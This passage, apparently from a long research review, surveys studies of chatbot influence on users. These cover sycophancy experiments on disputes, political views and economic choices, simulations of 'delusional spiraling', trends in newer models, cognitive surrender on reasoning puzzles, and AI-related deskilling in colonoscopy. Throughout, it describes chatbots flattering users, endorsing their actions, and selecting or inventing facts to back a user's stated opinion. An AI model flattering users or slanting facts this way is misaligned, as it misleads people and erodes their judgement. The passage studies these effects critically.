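| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever the unmodified chatbot chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the unmodified chatbot became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them had the wrong rule. The groups in the top two rows became much less confident, which was mostly appropriate because most of them had the wrong rule too.

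The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on discovery. Of the participants who saw confirming sequences, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those who saw contradicting ones, and this difference could be due to chance. Contradicting sequences were also a poor substitute for unselected ones. Another version of the chatbot was told to praise participants but not which sequences to offer, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, so praise did not make the chatbot worse than it was by default.

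A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people unusually easily in this task, because examples that confirm their belief could never reveal the mistake. The tenant, however, could discover a mistake by reading the meter or talking to a neighbour.

### A user who knows the chatbot may flatter

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested how well someone who reasons perfectly could learn to discount a chatbot's flattery. They were responding to reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long chatbot conversations. The Human Line Project has collected almost 300 such reports. Individual cases can't show whether sycophancy was the cause, so Chandra and colleagues built a simulation.

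In the simulation, a user starts out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, more often the one they currently find more likely. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

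A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies the odds of an answer by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%) for each reported fact that supports it. Reaching 99% confidence in the wrong answer therefore takes 12 more facts for it than against it. Users rarely became this confident in the wrong answer with an impartial chatbot, but half did with a chatbot that flattered in every reply, because it kept supporting whichever opinion they stated early on. Allowing the chatbot to report only true facts made this less common but did not prevent it, since the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention.

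Next, the researchers simulated users who know how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it does so. These users estimate both how sycophantic the chatbot is and whether the claim is true. Far fewer of them ended up sure of the wrong answer, but when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies, more did so than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, users noticed the flattery and stopped relying on the chatbot. A chatbot that reported only true facts misled these users more than one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

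So even perfect reasoning and a warning don't fully protect users, but the remaining risk to an informed user must be small. A perfect reasoner who is 99% sure of something is wrong at most about 1% of the time, provided their assumptions about the chatbot are right on average. Chandra and colleagues answer that even a tiny increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. Their simulated user has no source of information besides the chatbot. Real people reason less well but can ask someone else, so we can't use the model to estimate how often they become sure of something false.

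### Advice about quarrels

The best-known experiments on real users concern disputes between people. Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of material, including posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong.

| Material | Endorsed by humans | Endorsed by the models, on average |
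|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible actions | No comparison | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". That figure is a difference in percentage points, so for personal advice the models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did.

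These rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the user. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that such replies made up 57% to 86% of the replies to requests for advice, depending on the model. Humans explicitly endorsed the user in about 12% of all replies, and the models did so in 11% to 40%. Nine of the 11 models still endorsed users more often than humans did.

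The three experiments, with 2,405 participants, tested how agreement affects people. In two of them, people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with people who got critical ones.

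| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a human or an AI | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own dispute, in a live chat | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

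Neither the tone of the reply nor its stated source made a significant difference to either rating. People trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but it influenced them no more than the same reply labelled as AI-written. The content seems to have mattered most. In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot suggested considering the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the critical one suggested this much more often.

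However, none of the three experiments had a group without advice, and the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it wasn't a neutral comparison. We therefore can't tell which chatbot changed people's judgement. For example, if participants would have rated themselves 5 out of 7 without any conversation, and gave a 5 after support and a 4 after criticism, the critical chatbot would account for the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

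The researchers also chose ambiguous disputes for the live chats, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party. Nobody independently judged who was in the wrong, so we can't say that the people who felt more in the right were mistaken. The results do show that a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel can influence someone who was there and knows far more about it than the chatbot.

### One-sided facts and flattery

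*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, one instructed to question them, or one given neither instruction. The control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

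Compared with the control group, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot held views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and were 4.04 points more certain of them. People who talked to the disagreeable chatbot became 2.28 points less extreme. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, adds that GPT-4o without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Agreement can therefore harden opinions, but the effect was small even when researchers had told the chatbot to agree.

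The third experiment separated the effect of a sycophantic chatbot's facts from the effect of its validation. Some versions affirmed or challenged people's views with facts, and others did so without any. When the chatbots gave facts, people's views became more extreme with the agreeable one than with the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no difference. Validation made conversations more enjoyable but had little effect on opinions. This fits the information account of persuasion, since an agreeable chatbot that gives facts is in effect arguing for a position the user already holds, which also explains how it can harden an opinion without lavish praise.

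Participants did not notice the selection. They rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a study of spoken conversations, also suggests that validation has little effect on opinions. People in the UK talked to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who only recorded their own views. Sycophancy was not associated with changes of opinion, but almost every conversation was sycophantic, so there were few others to compare them with. When the researchers gave the chatbot no position to defend, opinions still moved in a pro-feminist direction on average, so the model's own slant seems to have outweighed its tendency to agree.

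### Choices that moved closer together

The strongest evidence against this view is a direct test of its main prediction. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 that economists often study, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and what to infer from a set of clues. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

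Suppose that, without a chatbot, people who lean towards generosity give the stranger $6 on average and people who lean against it give $2. If agreeable advice hardens what people already think, the $4 gap should grow. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 SD on average, even though it was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Choices moved closer together in ten of the 30 tasks and further apart in only one, counting results that were at least marginally significant. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 SD, so people were not just converging on the AI's mistakes.

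The more sycophantic chatbot tilted its arguments towards the user about twice as strongly as the less sycophantic one, and it narrowed the gap between participants' views less. But it did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

This result may not contradict Batista and Griffiths's theory, which is about a chatbot that only ever confirms what the user thinks. When a chatbot gives 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones, nearly four in ten of its arguments are still opposing, and some of those will be new to the user. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more objective facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people also expect some flattery and adjust for it, so only an unusual amount misleads them.

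It is less clear whether choices would also converge in personal disputes. An investment problem comes with a full description, so a chatbot can supply facts and calculations that the user has missed. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account of what happened, so equally biased advice could do more harm.

### Three weeks of agreeable advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study of personal advice. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot talked to it about topics such as relationships, careers and habits every other day for three weeks.

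The results give little support to the idea that agreement makes people steadily more certain. After conversations, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but no more certain than people who used the neutral one. Their certainty did not grow over the three weeks. They also scored the same as the neutral group on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong.

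In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues studied conflicts between people. After one conversation, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral chatbot, and were just as willing to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues asked somewhat different questions, but this result makes it more plausible that much of the effect they found came from the critical chatbot.

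Ibrahim and colleagues did find that people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before, but came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. If this led people to consult their friends less, they would lose some of the disagreement that might correct a bad judgement. The three-week study was too short to show whether that happens.

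The experiment also did not test what happens when a chatbot reinforces one belief for weeks, as has been reported in cases of delusion. Participants could choose from 16 topics, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

### Deciding when agreement is excessive

Many of the figures on sycophancy depend on someone's judgement of what the chatbot should have said. For the Reddit posts, Cheng and colleagues used the verdict in the top comment as the standard. In one post, a visitor had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. The top commenter said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Many people would agree with the commenter, but this is a question of manners, and others might disagree.

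Humans score 0% on this dataset only because the researchers selected posts where the Reddit crowd had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A single reader would have disagreed with some of those verdicts. The models had to answer "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong", so random answers would have cleared about half the posters, close to the models' actual average of 51%. The results for personal advice are better evidence that the models favour the user. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the Reddit verdicts with the judgements of paid online workers, although the work still reflects mainly American norms.

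People sometimes do need support. Someone who has just left a violent partner and wonders whether they overreacted may be right to want reassurance. Batista and Griffiths point out that in creative work, it is often correct to go along with the user's idea. Myra Cheng told the Mountain View Voice (*That's a great point*, 2026) that the harder problem is reducing sycophancy while keeping models useful.

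Tests with factual answers avoid some of these problems but can overstate sycophancy. Iyer describes *SycEval*, which found sycophancy in 58% of its tests of older models on mathematics and medical questions. That figure includes cases in which a user rightly corrected the chatbot. According to Batista and Griffiths, the chatbots changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Chandra and colleagues relied on the 58% figure when they estimated that real chatbots flatter in 50% to 70% of replies, so their estimate is probably too high.

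### How sycophantic newer models are

Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them. Newer models do much better on the older kind of test, which checks whether a model will endorse a claim because the user believes it. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent small and mid-sized models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave sycophantic answers 0% to 6.7% of the time. The samples were small, and the paper concludes only that these tests are now too easy to show differences between models. It does not conclude that sycophancy has gone.

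More subtle forms of sycophancy remain. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's Gemini models had an average sycophancy score of 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.83 in 2.5 and 1.48 in 3.0, so the score rose in one generation and fell almost as far in the next.

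Such figures may not match what users see. Researchers usually send questions straight to a model through a developer interface, while most people use an app that adds its own instructions and settings. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two for recent versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and found different rates of sycophancy.

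Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* that chatbots trained to sound warmer lost up to 30% of their accuracy and were 40% more likely to go along with a user's false belief. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that tone made no difference, because they kept the content of the replies the same, whereas training for warmth changed what the chatbots said.

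### What users choose

Companies train models partly on users' ratings. If users rate agreement highly, this could make the models more sycophantic, and companies that made their models less sycophantic might lose customers. Cheng and colleagues call this a perverse incentive. In their experiments, people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and in the live chats they were 13% more willing to use the sycophantic chatbot again. But the alternative was a chatbot that told them they had behaved badly, so these results show only that people prefer approval to condemnation.

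In a fairer test, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and pick one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who were making economic decisions, found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although that difference was only marginally significant. The two results are compatible if people like a moderate amount of agreement, especially about personal matters, but dislike more than that. Companies would then have a reason to keep models mildly sycophantic but not to make them more so, which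 fits the lack of an upward trend in sycophancy across the 102 models.

User ratings are the usual explanation for sycophancy, but they may not be its only source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that explanation and measures sycophancy at successive stages of training to find where it emerges.

Companies also sometimes act against sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described as "noticeably more sycophantic". *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the company later trained GPT-5 with a signal that targeted sycophancy. But the GPT-4o update caused a public backlash because its flattery was obvious. Users are less likely to complain about a one-sided choice of facts, which they tend to mistake for objectivity.

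## The view that AI reduces the reasoning people do

A biased chatbot moves people towards its own views, and an agreeable one can make their existing views more extreme. Some psychologists think the main harm is that people who can get a ready answer, whichever side it favours, do less of the reasoning themselves and seldom ask whether they know enough to answer at all. This could matter even when the AI is right, because someone who has not worked through a problem may not notice when the next answer is wrong.

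The view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people think less while AI is available, and the second is that they gradually become less able to think without it. The evidence for the first is much better.

### Intuition, deliberation and a third system

Psychologists often divide reasoning into two kinds. Intuitive reasoning is fast and takes little effort, as when someone recognises an angry face. Deliberate reasoning is slower and goes step by step. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made these widely known as System 1 and System 2. On the usual account, people start with an intuitive answer and deliberate only if they notice a conflict or feel unsure.

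A well-known puzzle shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* combined this puzzle with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. The solutions are easy to understand once explained, but finding them often means rejecting a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately.

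Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that this account is incomplete because it assumes all thinking happens in a person's head. They add a System 3, artificial cognition, which is reasoning that an AI system does and a person draws on. People can use it in two main ways. In cognitive offloading, they hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the result. Nave's example, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), is using a calculator for the arithmetic while still doing the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own.

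Surrender is a broader idea than automation bias, which researchers measure by the errors it causes. A person can also surrender to an AI that is right, but this is hard to observe because someone who copies a correct answer gives the same answer as someone who checks it first. Shaw and Nave therefore needed an AI that was sometimes wrong.

### Seven puzzles with a chatbot available

The 1,372 participants in the three experiments answered 9,593 puzzles in total. Each person got seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, reworded so that people would be less likely to recognise them. A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared beside the puzzles, and participants could ask it anything or ignore it.

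Hidden instructions determined how the chatbot answered questions about the current puzzle. For each puzzle, it was randomly assigned to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one (10 cents, for the bat and ball). It added a short explanation either way, and gave the wrong answers just as confidently. On any other subject it behaved normally.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so access raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points in one case and lowered it by about 14 in the other. (Shaw and Nave round the second figure to 15.)

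These averages include the many puzzles on which participants didn't consult the chatbot. They consulted it on a little over half, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

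Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than the rest.

### A time limit, then a bonus

In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. In both experiments, everyone had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, which served as the comparison without AI.

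| Experiment | No AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The chatbot columns for the second experiment include only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, which makes the gap between those columns look wider than in the other two experiments.

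The time limit made people worse at the puzzles whether or not they had help. It did not make them more willing to accept the chatbot's wrong answers, which they followed 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Regular users with 30 seconds and a correct chatbot solved 71.3% of the puzzles, far more than people solved alone with no limit.

The bonus and feedback had a clearer effect on how people used the chatbot. People who received both rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group that received neither. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave conclude that surrender can be reduced but not eliminated.

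However, people with the bonus and feedback also did much better without AI. With a wrong chatbot, they scored 18.7 points below their own unaided score, while the other group scored 11.7 points below theirs. The difference between these gaps is uncertain because the unaided scores come from one puzzle per person, but the table contains no evidence that motivation reduced the harm from faulty advice. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which let people discover that the chatbot was unreliable, something ordinary users often cannot do.

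People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less often, but when they did, they followed its wrong answers about as often as others. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, however, they found that these people followed its wrong answers less often than others did.

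### Whether a wrong answer means less thinking

These results are good evidence that people often adopt a chatbot's mistakes, but weaker evidence about how much people think, because the experiments mostly recorded people's answers.

The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. In the first experiment, people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and wrong answers on this kind of test are usually the intuitive ones. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents and then read "10 cents" in the chat would count as having surrendered. If the chatbot did not affect people who never opened the chat, and those who did open it were otherwise equally good at the puzzles, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 27 points among people who consulted it. On those assumptions, for every 100 times people consulted a wrong chatbot, they adopted its answer about 80 times, but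 would have got only about 27 of those 80 puzzles right alone. That is still a large effect, but about a third of what the 79.8% figure seems to suggest.

Getting these puzzles wrong also doesn't necessarily mean that someone failed to think. Stupple (2017) timed 391 people on the original three-puzzle test and found only a weak correlation between how long they took and how accurate they were. On two of the three puzzles, people who gave the intuitive answer took about as long as those who gave the right one. Some people apparently think hard and still answer 10 cents. Similarly, someone could read the chatbot's explanation carefully and be persuaded by a bad argument, which is a different problem from not thinking.

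Shaw acknowledged that the tasks were narrow, telling Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the experiments are a "clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and not a full account of how people use AI. Participants also had little reason to care about the puzzles. People might think much harder about a diagnosis or a mortgage, although the experiments with radiologists suggest that even experts working on serious problems can follow wrong advice.

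### Answering when "I don't know" would be better

Reasoning includes deciding whether one knows enough to answer, which accuracy scores can miss. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this decision in five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer questions about films. In the first experiment, people rarely declined once they had AI, and the four later experiments had much the same result.

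| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1b, AI on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2, AI on request | 17% | 1% |
| 3, AI on request | 32% | 2% |
| 4, AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

These figures are for people with no money at stake. In the fourth experiment, participants did not choose to consult the AI, so the effect can't be due only to the kind of person who asks for help. The figure without AI was lower in the second experiment, possibly because people had to rate their confidence after every question, which could have encouraged guessing.

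Across the experiments without stakes, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. They attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. But AI made people more confident. Confidence nearly doubled among people with money at stake, from 37.7 to 73.5 out of 100, and rose even more among those without.

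A correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing, so people should have answered only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, people without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, which works out to an average loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI declined 8% and got 16% right, for an average loss of about 36 cents.

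With money at stake, people asked for the AI's advice less often, on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment, and got somewhat more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI reduces people's willingness to suspend judgement, not their capacity to do so. The distinction matters because a lack of willingness should be much easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

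The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, so the experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in general. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, which were often right, though all three failed on the hardest question.

The AI was a poor source for these questions, but relying on it may still have been sensible for participants. If a friend who has seen *Bend It Like Beckham* tells someone the colour of the team's uniform, it would be odd for them to keep saying "I don't know". Participants had no warning that the AI was bad at such questions, and many had probably found it right about other things. They may have overestimated the AI rather than stopped reasoning. Nobody has yet tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, or whether they would start saying it again after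 learning where the AI fails.

### Office workers and essay writers

All of these experiments lasted a single session. To study the effects of regular AI use, researchers have questioned users and recorded brain activity over several sessions. Two studies from 2025 are especially well known, although neither shows that people lose the ability to reason.

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week. The workers described 936 occasions when they had used it and how much critical thinking they had done. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Many said their effort had moved from producing work to checking it and fitting it together.

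This fits what Shaw and Nave found about trust, but people are poor judges of how hard they have thought. The survey measured confidence and effort at the same time, so the link between them could have several causes. Workers may trust AI most on simple tasks, which need little critical thinking. And someone who puts less effort into a routine email because AI drafted it may have lost nothing.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays over three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated, was weakest in the ChatGPT users. They also had more trouble quoting from essays they had just written. In a fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and their connectivity was still weaker than that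 of people who had been writing unaided.

People can be expected to remember less of a text they did not entirely write. Their poorer recall shows that they were less involved in those essays, but it is little evidence of whether they could still write a good one. Only the fourth session bears on lasting effects, and just 18 people took part, divided between those giving up ChatGPT and those starting to use it. The unaided writers had also practised writing without help three times by then, so the difference may reflect that practice rather than a decline among the ChatGPT users. Weaker connectivity is also not the same as weaker reasoning, since the brain can become more efficient as a task gets easier.

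Questionnaires for individual users have the same problem. *PAUSE* (2026), a self-reflection tool that draws on both studies, asks people whether it has become harder for them to hold a long argument in their head. A person could truthfully answer "often" because of age, tiredness or a noisy office.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

Medicine offers a better test because doctors sometimes work with AI and sometimes without it, and hospitals record the results. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

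Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. As part of a trial, the AI was switched on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for nearly 28 years on average.

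In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and attentive without it. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when they had AI, which might be how they start to become less attentive.

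If AI caused the fall, the finding is serious, because experienced doctors would have lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this extra work could have affected the doctors' performance (comment for Science Media Centre UK, republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

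The results from the days with AI raise another doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before it was introduced. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If it had helped these doctors at all and the patients had been similar, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4%. One explanation is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, in which case the rate would have fallen even if AI had not been introduced.

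Budzyń and colleagues suggest a different explanation. The doctors in those randomised trials also alternated between working with and without AI, so their unaided performance may have worsened and made the AI look more helpful than it was. The Polish data fit either explanation. Adjusting for recorded differences can't show which is right, because the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases.

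*Augmentation or erosion* reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning, and the Polish study was the only direct evidence it found that doctors lose skill after using AI. A longer trial from Norway has since tested this again and found a different result.

### A longer trial in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors between November 2021 and June 2025. Each did a series of colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 millimetres across.

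| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland, where the odds dropped to 0.69 times their earlier level. Three of the six got worse and three got better, as we would expect if the changes were mostly chance.

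This makes a large, permanent loss of skill less likely. The two studies don't contradict each other, though, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI might reduce unaided performance only while doctors are using it regularly, and that the effect fades after they stop. Such an effect would be closer to a lapse in attention than a loss of ability.

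The Norwegian trial might have missed a loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning. Their third series took place on average about 17 months after their first, and the extra practice could have hidden some harm caused by the AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that last series.

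Ordinary learning also makes it harder to interpret a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss. Doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. The study had no group that never had AI, so we can't tell whether they would have improved more without it.

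### Calculators and lost ability

The usual reply to worries about AI and reasoning is that people have always handed mental work to tools. Few people now do long division by hand or memorise telephone numbers, and most would say they are no worse off. If AI is better at a task, people can spend the effort saved on something else. Shaw and Nave accept much of this, saying that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

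Nave answers that a calculator does one specific job, whereas a chatbot can make the whole decision. A calculator is also almost never wrong, so its users rarely need the skill it replaces. LLMs make mistakes that are hard to predict, and users may need the skill they have handed over to the model to catch them.

But whether someone is offloading or surrendering depends on what they are thinking, and Shaw and Nave can tell the two apart only when the AI is wrong. They count people as offloading if they reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle, and as surrendering if they accept it. The 73.2% figure therefore doesn't mean that about three-quarters of everyday AI use is surrender. Each participant took part only once, so the experiments also can't show that reasoning declines through disuse, which Wharton Executive Education presents as a risk for organisations.

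A person can also keep making a mistake without losing any general ability. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who had worked with a biased AI kept repeating its error, but they still classified nearly all the other clear-cut samples correctly. They had learned something false, and a few examples with the right answers might be enough to correct it.

To show that AI use destroys an ability, researchers would need to randomly assign people to work with or without AI for months and then test everyone without it. The test should use the same material for both groups, such as recorded colonoscopies with a known number of growths, so that a change in patients could not explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI.

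The researchers would then have to find out what kind of loss they had measured. If a bonus for accuracy brought people back to the level of the group without AI, they could still do the task but had become less willing to make an effort. If a few days of practice closed the gap, they had probably got out of the habit of looking carefully. Only a gap that remained after both the bonus and the practice would be good evidence of lost ability. Beginners would need a separate comparison, because someone who learns a job with AI may never acquire the skill, and a test for decline would not detect that.

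Even a real loss of skill could be harmless if people rarely need the skill. They need it when the AI is unavailable or makes a mistake that only a skilled person would notice. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, so if they had become worse at working unaided, this would have affected many patients.

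## The view that AI can improve beliefs and group deliberation

Some psychologists and political scientists think that AI influence is not harmful in itself, because an AI that can persuade people of something false should also be able to correct their mistakes. If someone believes that the moon landings were faked, a chatbot that changes their mind has improved their judgement. An AI that helps political opponents understand each other might improve the judgement of both. Some of these researchers also ran the persuasion experiments described earlier. They take the risks seriously but think the outcome depends mainly on what the AI tells people.

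### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

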